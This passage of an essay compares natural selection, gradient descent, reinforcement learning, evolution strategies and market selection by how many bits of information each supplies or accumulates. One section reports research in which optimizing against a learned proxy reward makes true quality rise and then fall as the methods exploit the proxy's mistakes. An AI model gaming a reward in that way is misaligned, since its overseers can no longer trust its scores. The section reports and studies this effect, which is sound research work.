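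Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation, but not the idea that some limit exists. Biologists had other arguments for a limit, and the human genome turned out to have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes. That many genes would fit within 25 megabytes, but also within a much larger limit.

The physicist David MacKay had already found that sex makes a similar difference to speed. In his model, a population that varies only by mutation gains up to about one bit per generation, while one that recombines its genes can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the number of sites in the genome. For 100 million sites, that is around 10,000 bits. But MacKay assumed that every site adds separately to fitness and that the least fit half always die. In real organisms, a gene's effect on fitness often depends on other genes. A better digestive enzyme, for example,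 is useless to an animal if another mutation has disabled the gene that switches it on.

MacKay also counts bits differently. His measure is based on how many sites have the better variant, and one bit of information can improve many sites at once. Wei Dai illustrates this with a student who has to guess the answers to a true-or-false test of 100 questions. A friend who has seen the answers can send only one bit, which tells the student whether most of them are "true". If the student gives the majority answer every time, he gets about 54 right on average, four more than he would by guessing without the bit.

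Wei Dai also objected that choosing which half of a population dies takes far more than one bit. For 1,000 animals, it takes about 995 bits. Yudkowsky replied that the choice of survivors could encode a message this long, but the message would not end up in the gene frequencies once mating had reshuffled the genes.

### Information as departure from neutral evolution

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit on how much information selection can accumulate. They imagine a population evolving many times from the same start, with and without selection. Mutation and chance make every run different, so each case gives a probability distribution over results. The information that selection has accumulated is the KL divergence of the distribution with selection from the one without it. If selection produces the same n DNA letters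 in every run, and those letters would otherwise be random, it has accumulated 2n bits.

Hledík and colleagues define this information at three levels. The population level covers the full set of genotype frequencies, the genotype level covers the genome of one individual drawn at random, and the phenotype level covers that individual's traits. The amount of information can't increase from one level to the next.

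For example, suppose that without selection, half the runs end with everyone carrying variant A and half with everyone carrying variant B. If selection instead keeps the two variants equally common in every run, it has changed the population drastically. But a randomly drawn individual still has an even chance of carrying A, so the genotype-level information is zero. Information can also be lost between genotype and phenotype. If plants with A are on average only slightly taller than plants with B, selection can control which variant they carry without much control over their height.

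Hledík and colleagues prove that the information at the population level can grow per generation by no more than

k × N × C

where N is the population size and C is the cost of selection. The cost is the KL divergence between the parents that selection favors and parents drawn without regard to fitness. For the snails it is the 0.022 bits calculated above. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. A population of 1,000 asexual snails can therefore gain at most 22 bits in that generation.

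Population size matters because each of the N places in the next generation is a separate draw, and selection shifts every draw by C. Adding N × C over all generations gives the total effect of selection on the population's history. The final state is only one part of that history, so its divergence from neutral evolution can't exceed the total. Some of the effect is on the path the population took to reach that state.

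With weak selection, almost all of the effect goes into the final result. The table gives the formulas' results for a variant that starts with one carrier in an asexual population of 100, with no further mutation.

| Selection | Chance the variant takes over | Information gained | Total cost | Bits per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.1% advantage | 1.1% | 0.00007 bits | 0.0000007 bits | About 100 |
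| Only carriers reproduce | 100% | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits | 1 |

Under weak selection, a population can gain up to N bits per unit of cost, but under the strongest selection it gains only one. This is because most of the effect of the strongest selection goes into making a variant take over in a single generation, which is extremely unlikely under neutral evolution. Kimura left chance out of his model, as did Worden, a biologist who published a similar speed limit in 1995, so both arrived at limits close to the strong-selection figure. The cost can also be reduced if selection weakens once a variant is common, because the variant is then unlikely to disappear.

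Weak selection is efficient but slow. With the 0.1% advantage, a population gains about 100 times as much information per unit of cost as it does under the strongest selection, but only about 1/90,000 as much in total. To gain much information this way, it needs weak selection on many genes at once.

Hledík and colleagues simulated such a population to see how much information it could maintain against mutation. It had 40 individuals, each with 1,000 genes that came in a better and a worse version. Each better version raised fitness by 1%, each gene had a 1 in 2,000 chance of mutating per generation, and sex reshuffled the genes freely. The population started with the better version of about half its genes. It eventually settled at a level where selection maintained 88 bits of information using only 0.0012 bits per generation.

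That is 0.088 bits per gene, enough to raise the chance of having the better version from 50% to about 67%. Selection has only a slight effect on each gene, but the combined result is extremely unlikely by chance. If the objective is to have as many better versions as possible, an organism with about 670 out of 1,000 scores roughly 90 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The two measures nearly agree here because selection has moved almost the whole population far up the ranking.

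The 88 bits are the information the population holds, not what it gains per generation. Once the population reaches a steady state, it gains no more information, but selection still has a cost because it must keep removing new mutations. Weak selection can maintain more information per unit of this cost, up to about 74,000 bits in this population, compared with about 1,400 when selection is very strong.

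These reductions in the cost of selection depend on sexual recombination. In a larger simulation with 10,000 genes, populations without recombination maintained less information at every level of cost. Very strong selection did badly even with recombination, because it removed useful variants that happened to be in the same individuals as harmful ones.

The bound allows a gain of 600 bits per generation for a population with a cost of 0.03 bits and an effective size of 10,000 (a measure of how strongly chance affects its gene frequencies). At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. They also cite a 2014 estimate that selection constrains about 8.2% of the human genome, or roughly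 250 million letters. That is more than twice what Yudkowsky's calculation allowed, although many of those letters may carry less than two bits each.

### Selection as a noisy channel

*Selection As Noisy Channel* arrives at a much lower number by treating selection as a communication line. Selection prescribes a frequency for a gene variant in the next generation. The actual frequency differs because a finite number of offspring happen to be born and survive, as a poll of 500 voters differs from the election result. The question is how much the actual frequency reveals about the prescribed one. The answer is at most about

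½ log₂(1 + N × V) bits per generation

where V is the variance in the logarithm of fitness. A cost of 0.03 bits corresponds to a variance of about 0.04. With a population of 10,000, the formula then gives about 4.4 bits, while Hledík and colleagues' bound gives 300 when k is 1.

The results are compatible because the channel formula measures how precisely selection could transmit a varying message, while Hledík and colleagues measure how much selection changes the result. Suppose selection always favors dark moths over pale ones by the same amount. Anyone who knows the starting frequency of dark moths can work out in advance what selection prescribes, so the resulting frequency adds no information about it and the channel carries zero bits. But the population ends up with far more dark moths than it would have had without selection, so its KL divergence from neutral evolution is large.

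When N × V is small, the two formulas give nearly the same result. When it is large, the channel formula grows only with the logarithm of N × V, because sending a single number twice as precisely adds one bit. The channel formula is approximate because it treats the effect of luck as equally large at every frequency, although luck matters less when a variant is very rare or very common.

The essay then divides this capacity by Haldane's cost and concludes that most genetic variation must be neutral, because selection can't act on many genes at once. This is doubtful because the formula covers a single frequency, and a genome contains a great many. The essay also describes a noise floor: if a variant's advantage multiplied by the population size is well below 1, chance affects the variant's fate much more than selection does. In Hledík and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 genes, this product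 was only 0.4 for each gene, yet the genes together held 88 bits.

### What evolution can reach in feasible time

A high limit on the speed of selection doesn't guarantee that a population will reach a good design. Two computer scientists have studied which designs evolution can reach in a feasible time, meaning a number of generations that doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

In 2009 Leslie Valiant published a model in which evolution adjusts the rule an organism follows in responding to its surroundings. Suppose a bacterium can detect 100 chemicals, each present half the time and independently of the others. It does best if it makes an enzyme only when certain chemicals are all present. Valiant proved that evolution can find a rule of this kind in feasible time. Adding a correct chemical to the rule or dropping a wrong one tends to improve the bacterium's results, so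 selection can favor these changes.

Now suppose the bacterium should make the enzyme only when an odd number of chemicals from some particular set are present. Any rule based on the wrong set gives the right response exactly half the time, even if the set is wrong by only one chemical. A nearly correct rule is therefore no fitter than any other wrong rule, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. Valiant proved that evolution can't find rules of this kind in feasible time.

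An engineer could find the set of chemicals that determines the right response from a little over 100 examples, each recording which chemicals were present and what the right response was, by writing each example as an equation and solving the equations together. Selection can't do this because it acts only on a bacterium's overall success, not on individual cases. This is one of the few proven differences between what a selection process and an agent can do on the same problem. It's unclear how much it matters in nature, since organisms may rarely need to know whether the number of certain chemicals present is odd.

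Artem Kaznatcheev proved in 2019 that evolution may not even reach a local peak, meaning a genotype that no single mutation would improve. Biologists had usually assumed that populations reach such peaks fairly quickly. Kaznatcheev constructed cases with only one peak, where the number of steps a population needs to reach it, moving one beneficial mutation at a time, grows exponentially with the number of genes. Similarly, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 disks takes at least 18 quintillion moves to solve, even if every move is a step toward the solution.

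Kaznatcheev showed that when genes interact in more complicated ways, some problems are hard for every form of evolution, including those that accept harmful mutations along the way. This result depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in computer science that no fast method exists for a certain class of search problems. If the conjecture is true, engineers have no fast method that works on all these problems either, so the result doesn't show that they have an advantage over natural selection. Both of Kaznatcheev's results concern the hardest cases and don't show how often organisms face them.

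Hard problems can also prolong evolution. A population that never reaches a fitness peak can keep improving for as long as it survives, even if its environment never changes.

### Control over genomes

The bits in Haldane's cost and in Hledík and colleagues' bound measure how much selection controls which genes a population has. A population can gain bits without improving much, or at all, but Kimura took his 10⁸ bits to represent how much the organization of higher animals has improved over the past 500 million years.

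The strength of selection cancels in Haldane's formula, so the number of bits needed to fix a variant doesn't depend on how much the variant helps. Suppose one variant protects rabbits from a disease that kills a tenth of them, and another gives them 0.1% more offspring. If both start in one rabbit in 10,000, fixing either one takes about 13.3 bits.

The value of a bit can also change after selection produces it. Selection might give a population of hares white winter coats, and then the snow might stop coming. The genes for white coats would be as unlikely to have arisen by chance as before, but they would now make the hares easier for foxes to see. In the earlier yeast example, selection controlled which type took over while the average number of offspring fell.

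*The fitness value of information* (2009) draws the same distinction between the amount of information and its effect on fitness, and argues that the two are related in some circumstances, including a simple model of evolution in an uncertain environment. Lo and Zhao's model, in which lost growth equals a KL divergence, is a similar case. Even in these cases, fitness is only one possible objective.

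More genetic information doesn't always mean higher fitness. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, studies how much information organisms need to switch genes on and off correctly. Larger populations maintain more information and reach higher fitness, but selection also favors control systems that need less information for the same fitness. If one species needs 500 bits to regulate its genes and another needs 800 to do it equally well, the second holds more information but is no fitter.

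## Where gradient descent falls on the scale

Natural selection acts on the success of whole organisms. If a hare with five new mutations raises more young than its neighbors, its success doesn't show which of the mutations helped. Gradient descent uses much more detailed feedback. The backpropagation algorithm works backward from the network's error to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. For a network with eight billion parameters, a single training example produces eight billion of these values, one for each parameter.

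Calculating all of these slopes takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines. Measuring them by changing one parameter at a time would take eight billion runs. Trying random changes is also inefficient. A small random change to all eight billion parameters typically affects the loss about 1/90,000 as much as a step of the same size along the gradient, and half the time it increases the loss.

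Gradient descent can still miss improvements that selection could find. Suppose a network's gain in performance is the product of two parameters. If both are zero, changing either one alone does nothing, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent leaves them unchanged. Evolution has the same problem with a wheel, which is useless when half-built, but a mutation large enough to change both parameters at once could produce the improvement. In practice, networks start from random values, and if both parameters started at 0.01, gradient descent would increase both.

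Gradient descent also needs a score that changes smoothly, whereas selection needs only a comparison of results. If a program can only pass or fail a test, its score has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

### When selection follows the gradient

In a comment on *Optimisation*, the researcher Oly Sourbut responds to the earlier objection that gradient descent has no population. Sourbut says it can be viewed as a competition among all possible small steps, where the slope determines which step wins. However, the network never tries the losing steps, so the competition is only a way of describing the process. Another commenter suggests that the population is inside the network, and that training selects among circuits already present in its random starting values. As evidence, the commenter says that most parameters end up at zero, which another reader disputes.

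Sourbut has a stronger argument, a proof that a simplified form of natural selection moves along the gradient on average. A parent leaves one exact copy of itself and one mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The fitter the mutant, the better its chances. Suppose a mutation that lengthens a finch's beak by a millimeter wins 51% of the time, and an equally common one that shortens it by a millimeter wins 49% of the time. The average change per generation is then

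½ × 0.51 − ½ × 0.49 = 0.01 millimeters

Mutations that don't affect fitness cancel out on average, because each is as likely to be selected as its opposite. Across all traits, if a small mutation ε is selected with probability ½ + c(ε · ∇f), the average step is cσ²∇f, which points in the direction where fitness increases fastest. Here ∇f is the gradient of fitness, c is a positive constant, and σ² is the variance of mutations in each trait.

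The proof requires six conditions:

- The relationship between genome and fitness never changes.
- The genome is a fixed number of continuously varying values.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- Only a parent and its two offspring ever compete.
- Lineages don't exchange genes.

A large population in which genes mix thoroughly can replace the last two conditions. Sourbut acknowledges that none of the six is wholly true in nature. The yeast in the earlier example violates the first, because a cell's success depends on what its neighbors do.

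Even where the conditions hold, the two processes match only on average. In the beak example, each successful mutation moves the beak a full millimeter, and 49% of them move it the wrong way. The randomness also differs. In gradient descent, it comes from which training examples are in each batch, so two parameters that respond to the same feature of the data rise and fall together, whereas in Sourbut's model, random changes to two neutral traits are unrelated.

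The agreement in direction is also less surprising than it sounds, because if mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, and any average progress has to follow it. The proof doesn't show that the processes are equally fast, and backpropagation's advantage is its speed.

### How much information training supplies

Language models usually learn in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. According to Thinking Machines, the loss is usually around one bit per token, so a text of 10,000 tokens supplies roughly 10,000 bits.

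In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a math problem, and receives a reward that depends on the result. Each attempt is called an episode. If the reward is pass or fail and comes only at the end, an episode of 10,000 tokens supplies at most one bit of information.

The proof for the usual method, called policy gradient, is short. Each update is the product of two things:

update = S × A

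S is the direction in parameter space that would make the attempted answer more likely. Anyone can calculate it from the model and the answer without knowing whether the answer is right. So all the information about what earns a reward comes from A, a single number that compares the reward with an average. If A can take only two values, it supplies at most one bit of this information, however large the model is.

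An outcome that is easy to predict supplies much less information. The table compares a pass-or-fail reward with being shown the answer, for a problem with only one right answer.

| Chance of answering correctly | Pass-or-fail reward | Seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 bits | 16.6 bits |

Schulman's team trained a model on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. They used LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The smallest addition had 3 million parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion, yet training it worked as well as training all the model's parameters. This would be expected if reinforcement learning supplies few bits, but the experiment didn't measure the bits directly.

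Selection is similarly limited to one bit per generation in a species whose parents each leave two potential survivors. But a human generation takes about 25 years, while a model can attempt thousands of problems in an hour.

By this count, reinforcement learning should be extremely slow, yet *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points to strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It attributes them to the relevance of the bits. The single bit that marks an algebra solution as correct is entirely about algebra, while a stranger's ten-digit phone number on a web page can supply 33 bits that don't help with algebra at all.

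The essay's other evidence is that reinforcement learning works better than training a model to imitate its own successful answers, although imitation gives feedback on every token. This evidence is weaker because the model wrote those tokens itself, and the only new information is which answers succeeded. Both methods get at most one bit per attempt, so the comparison can't show that fewer bits are enough.

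The essay accepts that a shortage of bits limits how much reinforcement learning can change a model. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a skill the model already shows occasionally, but it couldn't teach a language from scratch, which is why it works so much better after pretraining.

The one-bit limit also depends on the training design. An AI research agent may work on a task for half an hour and leave a detailed record of what went wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that training reduces this record to one number, even when an evaluator has already worked out where the attempt failed. Schulman notes that training a model to predict what it will observe might extract more information.

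### Storage in networks and genomes

Researchers can measure how much a network stores by training it on data that contains a known amount of information. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that language models can store about two bits per parameter. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

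A model with 8 billion parameters can store 2 to 3.6 gigabytes if each parameter stores 2 to 3.6 bits. The human genome has room for 0.75 gigabytes, about as much as a model with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. If we count only the 8.2% of the genome that selection appears to constrain, a model with 140 to 250 million parameters would be enough.

These figures compare storage for different things. What a person learns in school is stored in the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, not in the genome. The genome is closer to the program that builds and trains a network, and that program can take up less than a megabyte.

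Capacity is also a poor measure of how much information a process supplied. Meta trained its eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens. At one bit per token, that is 500 to 900 times what the model can store. In reinforcement learning, capacity can far exceed the information supplied. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in 2025, went through about 5.3 million episodes, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits, while its 671 billion parameters can store more than a trillion.

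Kimura's estimate for natural selection since the Cambrian was 10⁸ bits, about 19 times the limit for that training run. This ratio can't be used to rank the two processes, because Kimura's bits measure how unlikely today's genomes would be by chance, while the limit for the training run is a cap on how much information the updates could carry about the reward.

### Tuning language models by evolution strategies

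Evolution strategies improve a network without calculating slopes through it. The algorithm makes N copies of a model, adds small random changes to every parameter, and scores each copy on a task. It then moves the original model toward the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙ εₙ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, εₙ for the random changes to copy n, and Zₙ for that copy's score, rescaled so that the scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The number α sets the step size.

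Evolution strategies resemble natural selection, but the next model is a weighted combination of changes instead of the best copy. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the method as a way of approximating a gradient. The method uses only scores, as selection does, but combines them into a direction. *Iterative RandOpt*, a project page from MIT, explains that reinforcement learning samples different answers from one model, while evolution strategies sample slightly different models.

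Earlier researchers had often used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters, so training billions of parameters this way seemed impractical. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a population of only 30 on models with up to eight billion parameters. They tested seven models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 4, 5 and 8 can make 36 as 8 × 5 − 4. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each of five of the models solved.

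| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods got the same number of puzzle attempts. Qiu and colleagues adjusted the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run. In most cases, evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning's final result with less than a fifth of the attempts. The smallest model solved almost nothing at first, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successes to reinforce, but changing the parameters at random could still produce copies that did better. The comparison covers only one kind of puzzle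 and a few fairly small models, so it doesn't establish a general ranking.

Why 30 copies were enough is a puzzle. If all of a billion parameters mattered equally, the direction estimated from 30 random changes would be almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.0002 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction). Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters. If only 100 directions affected the score, the cosine within those directions would be about 0.5, and random movement in the others would not affect the score.

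They also point out that reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every token, so it is hard to tell which of thousands of choices led to a success. In their version of evolution strategies, each copy of the model answers without any randomness, so differences in score between copies come only from the changes to their parameters.

Fewer than 30 copies can also be enough. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace much of the apparent need for 30 to the rescaling of scores. With two copies, rescaled scores are always the same distance apart unless they tie, whether one copy solved one extra problem or fifty. Without rescaling, two copies were enough to improve capable models on grade-school math and on classifying questions. Ties remain a problem because two copies with equal scores give no direction. Cho and Han derived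 a formula for how often ties occur, and its predictions were off by 0.02 on average across 12 setups.

These small populations all started from pretrained models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that pretraining itself needs large populations. This fits the idea that a pretrained model is already close to many useful skills, while a network with random parameters has a lot to learn in many directions at once.

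### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the clearest test of a common scale. It compares two ways of getting better answers from the same model: best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model. Both are measured by KL divergence from the starting model.

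For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated from the number of drafts. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that a given answer beats. For a single draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts scores below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draft to produce an answer at level u. With four drafts, the very best answers become four times as likely and median ones half as likely.

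KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For the best of n drafts, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Four drafts give 0.64 nats, and 1,000 give 5.9. The derivation assumes that no two drafts tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that the result is only an upper bound when the same answer can come up twice.

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model with six billion parameters in place of a human judge and called its scores "gold". This model labeled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer it would prefer. Both methods then optimized the smaller models' scores as a proxy for the gold score.

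The gold score rose at first and later fell, as the methods exploited the proxy's mistakes. But it followed a different curve for each method. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

with different values of α and β for each method and proxy. The table uses invented values to show the pattern: α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

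| KL divergence | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 25 nats | 0.00 | 1.29 |

Best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, where reinforcement learning is still improving, and has lost all its gains by 25 nats. The divergence alone therefore doesn't determine which method improved the answers more, or whether either improved them at all.

Divergence worked much better within a single method. The team chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 drafts, and the curve correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The starting models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters also reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence.

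The methods differ because they move the model in different ways. Best-of-n only reweights answers that the starting model already gives, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement is unrelated to the reward. If a model switched to British spelling during training, its divergence would rise even if spelling didn't affect the reward. A small change can also improve the answers a great deal while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advised against using KL divergence to compare methods.

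The methods looked more alike when the team compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. But a proxy score measures success at one particular task, so it can't serve as a general scale for processes with different objectives.

Later experiments found further cases of both problems. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and found that performance again rose and then fell. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give shorter answers, evolution strategies scored 0.92 at an average divergence of 0.81, while a reinforcement learning method scored 0.91 at 1.59. The reinforcement learning method moved the model about twice as far for nearly the same score.

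Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain what divergence does limit. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a method that moves the model by K nats can raise average quality by at most

σ√(2K)

At 5.9 nats, the limit is about 3.4 standard deviations. The best of 1,000 drafts, chosen by a perfect judge, averages 3.2, so best-of-n comes close to the limit. A method whose divergence comes partly from irrelevant changes will fall further short. Two methods with equal divergence therefore have the same limit but can differ greatly in how much they achieve.

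The data used to train the proxy also limits the gain. With M comparisons, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)), even if every compared answer is relevant to the question. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. When Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a 70-billion-parameter judge, the best gains grew about as slowly as the formula predicts, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm of M fit almost equally well.

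Best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. The idealized form reweights a fixed set of the starting model's answers instead of training a network, so the experiment doesn't show how much divergence real training would waste.

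## Where market competition falls on the scale

Markets select among firms and traders, but they also coordinate people who already have plans, as when a farmer with wheat to sell and a miller who needs wheat agree on a price. This coordination would continue even if nobody ever went bankrupt, so selection may not be why a market works well.

### Sensible results without sensible people

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that selection alone could make businesses look as if they had calculated the best course. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic later, and the drivers on it will look wise. If there were eight roads, being on the right one would count as three bits of optimization, none of them due to planning. Alchian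 added that a business needs only a profit to survive, not the largest possible one. Similarly, a driver who reaches the next station stays on the road even if another route would have been shorter.

Gary Becker got a similar result in 1962, which *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) treats as the origin of research on random traders. Suppose shoppers have $12 each and spend a random share of it on apples and the rest on bread. When apples cost $1, the average shopper buys six, and when they cost $2, three. Demand falls as the price rises, just as it would if the shoppers had thought about it. No shopper is eliminated, so the fall in demand comes from the limited budget, not from selection.

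### Traders who bid at random

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested random choice in a working market. The market was a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. The six buyers each knew only what a unit was worth to them, and the six sellers each knew only what a unit would cost them to supply. If a buyer values a unit at $120 and it costs a seller $70, trading it creates a gain of $50, whatever price they agree on. Efficiency is the total gain achieved as a share of the largest possible gain.

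The traders were business students in some runs and programs in others. The programs named random prices between 1 and 200, with no memory, learning or strategy. One version could name any price in that range, while the other could not offer a price at which it would lose money. According to Ladley, the students and the programs that avoided losses both reached about 99% efficiency, while the unrestricted programs reached about 90% or less. Sunder recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain these results.

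Repetition explains much of why random bidding can still produce good trades. Suppose a lamp is worth $100 to a buyer and nothing to its owner, and each names a random price between $0 and $100. The bid is at least as high as the asking price half the time. If they can name new prices for up to ten rounds, they will trade 99.9% of the time. The auction's rules turn random bidding into a search by discarding failed offers and keeping the first pair that works.

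That search needs enough attempts. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari noticed in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (2011) that Gode and Sunder's program deleted all outstanding offers after every trade, which made everyone draw new prices. In their own version with 200 traders, average efficiency was 91% with this rule and 50% when each trader made a single offer that stayed in place.

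Other rules help by preventing inefficient trades, such as when a buyer who barely wants a unit gets it instead of one who values it highly. Sunder analyzes a simple market with only one worthwhile trade and any number of such rivals. Allocating the unit at random can bring efficiency close to zero. Making offers binding and giving priority to the best prices keeps expected efficiency at 75% or above, and also letting both sides make offers keeps it at 81% or above.

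Gode and Sunder credited the result to the market and described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose it. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but doesn't know what the unit is worth to her, so she has to refuse bad deals herself. They also dispute that prices settled down. Within a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.5 with the random programs, and 1.7 with either people or a program that had a simple form of learning.

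The objection is right about the ban on losses, so the traders deserve some of the credit for the 99%, though they need very little ability to earn it. Steady prices seem to require more ability, but a market can realize nearly all the gains from trade without steady prices.

Greater ability doesn't guarantee a more efficient market, either. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran double auctions among 22 language-model traders told to maximize profit. Average efficiency per round was 36–67% with GPT-5.4, 58–83% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 79–91% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The GPT-5.4 traders often improved their offers a cent at a time without closing a deal, and averaged between two and four trades a round when six would have been ideal. Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

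*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes from Gode and Sunder's work that a market's structure matters more than its traders' sophistication. There is good evidence that structure matters a great deal. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), the same artificial traders reached 56% efficiency when they bargained in pairs and 89% in a call market, which collects offers before matching them. But when Struski and colleagues kept the rules fixed, efficiency varied by more than 33 percentage points from one model to another.

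### How wealth moves between bettors

None of these experiments eliminated unsuccessful traders. A betting market shows what selection adds. Suppose Ruth and Omar bet every day on whether it will rain. Each divides all their money between rain and no rain according to how likely they think each is, so Ruth puts 75% on rain and Omar puts 50%. They then split the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the actual weather. If both start with $100 and it rains, Ruth gets $120 and Omar gets $80.

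Ruth's share of the money has risen from 50% to 60%. *Selection As Noisy Channel* notes that this is the same reweighting as in natural selection. A bettor's share of the wealth corresponds to a type's share of the population, and the probability the bettor gave to the actual outcome corresponds to the type's fitness.

In the long run, the money goes to the bettor whose estimate has the smaller KL divergence from the true odds. If it rains on 70% of days, the divergence is 0.009 bits for Ruth and 0.119 for Omar. The difference is 0.11 bits a day, so Omar's wealth relative to Ruth's halves about every nine days on average.

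The market's estimate of the chance of rain is the average of the bettors' estimates, weighted by wealth. It starts at 62.5% and ends up near Ruth's 75%, because selection can't produce an estimate that nobody holds. Selection can even make the market's estimate less accurate. If it rains on 62% of days, the opening estimate is almost perfect. But Omar's divergence is slightly smaller than Ruth's in that case, so he gradually takes her money and the market's estimate moves to 50%.

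Forecasting allows a
 selection process, such as a betting market, to be compared in bits with an agent, such as a single bettor. Each forecast receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to what happened. The market's total penalty exceeds the best bettor's by at most −log₂ of that bettor's initial share of the wealth, however long the betting lasts. With 1,024 bettors who start with equal wealth, the limit is ten bits. In the long run, the market therefore forecasts almost as well as its best bettor, even though its rules contain no information about what is being forecast.

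### When accurate traders survive

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets favor accurate traders. In 2006, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that if traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible outcome, those with less accurate beliefs than their rivals eventually lose almost all their wealth, whatever their attitudes to risk. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirms the hypothesis for markets of this kind whose traders learn in different ways.

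Without those conditions, the more accurate trader may not survive. If Ruth spends a tenth of her money every day and Omar spends none of his, she loses 0.15 bits a day relative to him. That is more than the 0.11 bits she gains from forecasting better, so her share of the market's money shrinks toward zero. If traders can't bet on some outcomes, a mistaken belief can also help a trader survive by making them save more.

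*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) extends the analysis to traders who learn by different methods. Suppose one trader considers only three possible frequencies of rain, 60%, 70% and 80%, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' theorem. Another keeps estimating the frequency from past weather. If the true frequency is 70%, the first trader soon settles on it. The second gets ever closer to it, but keeps losing money and eventually has almost nothing left.

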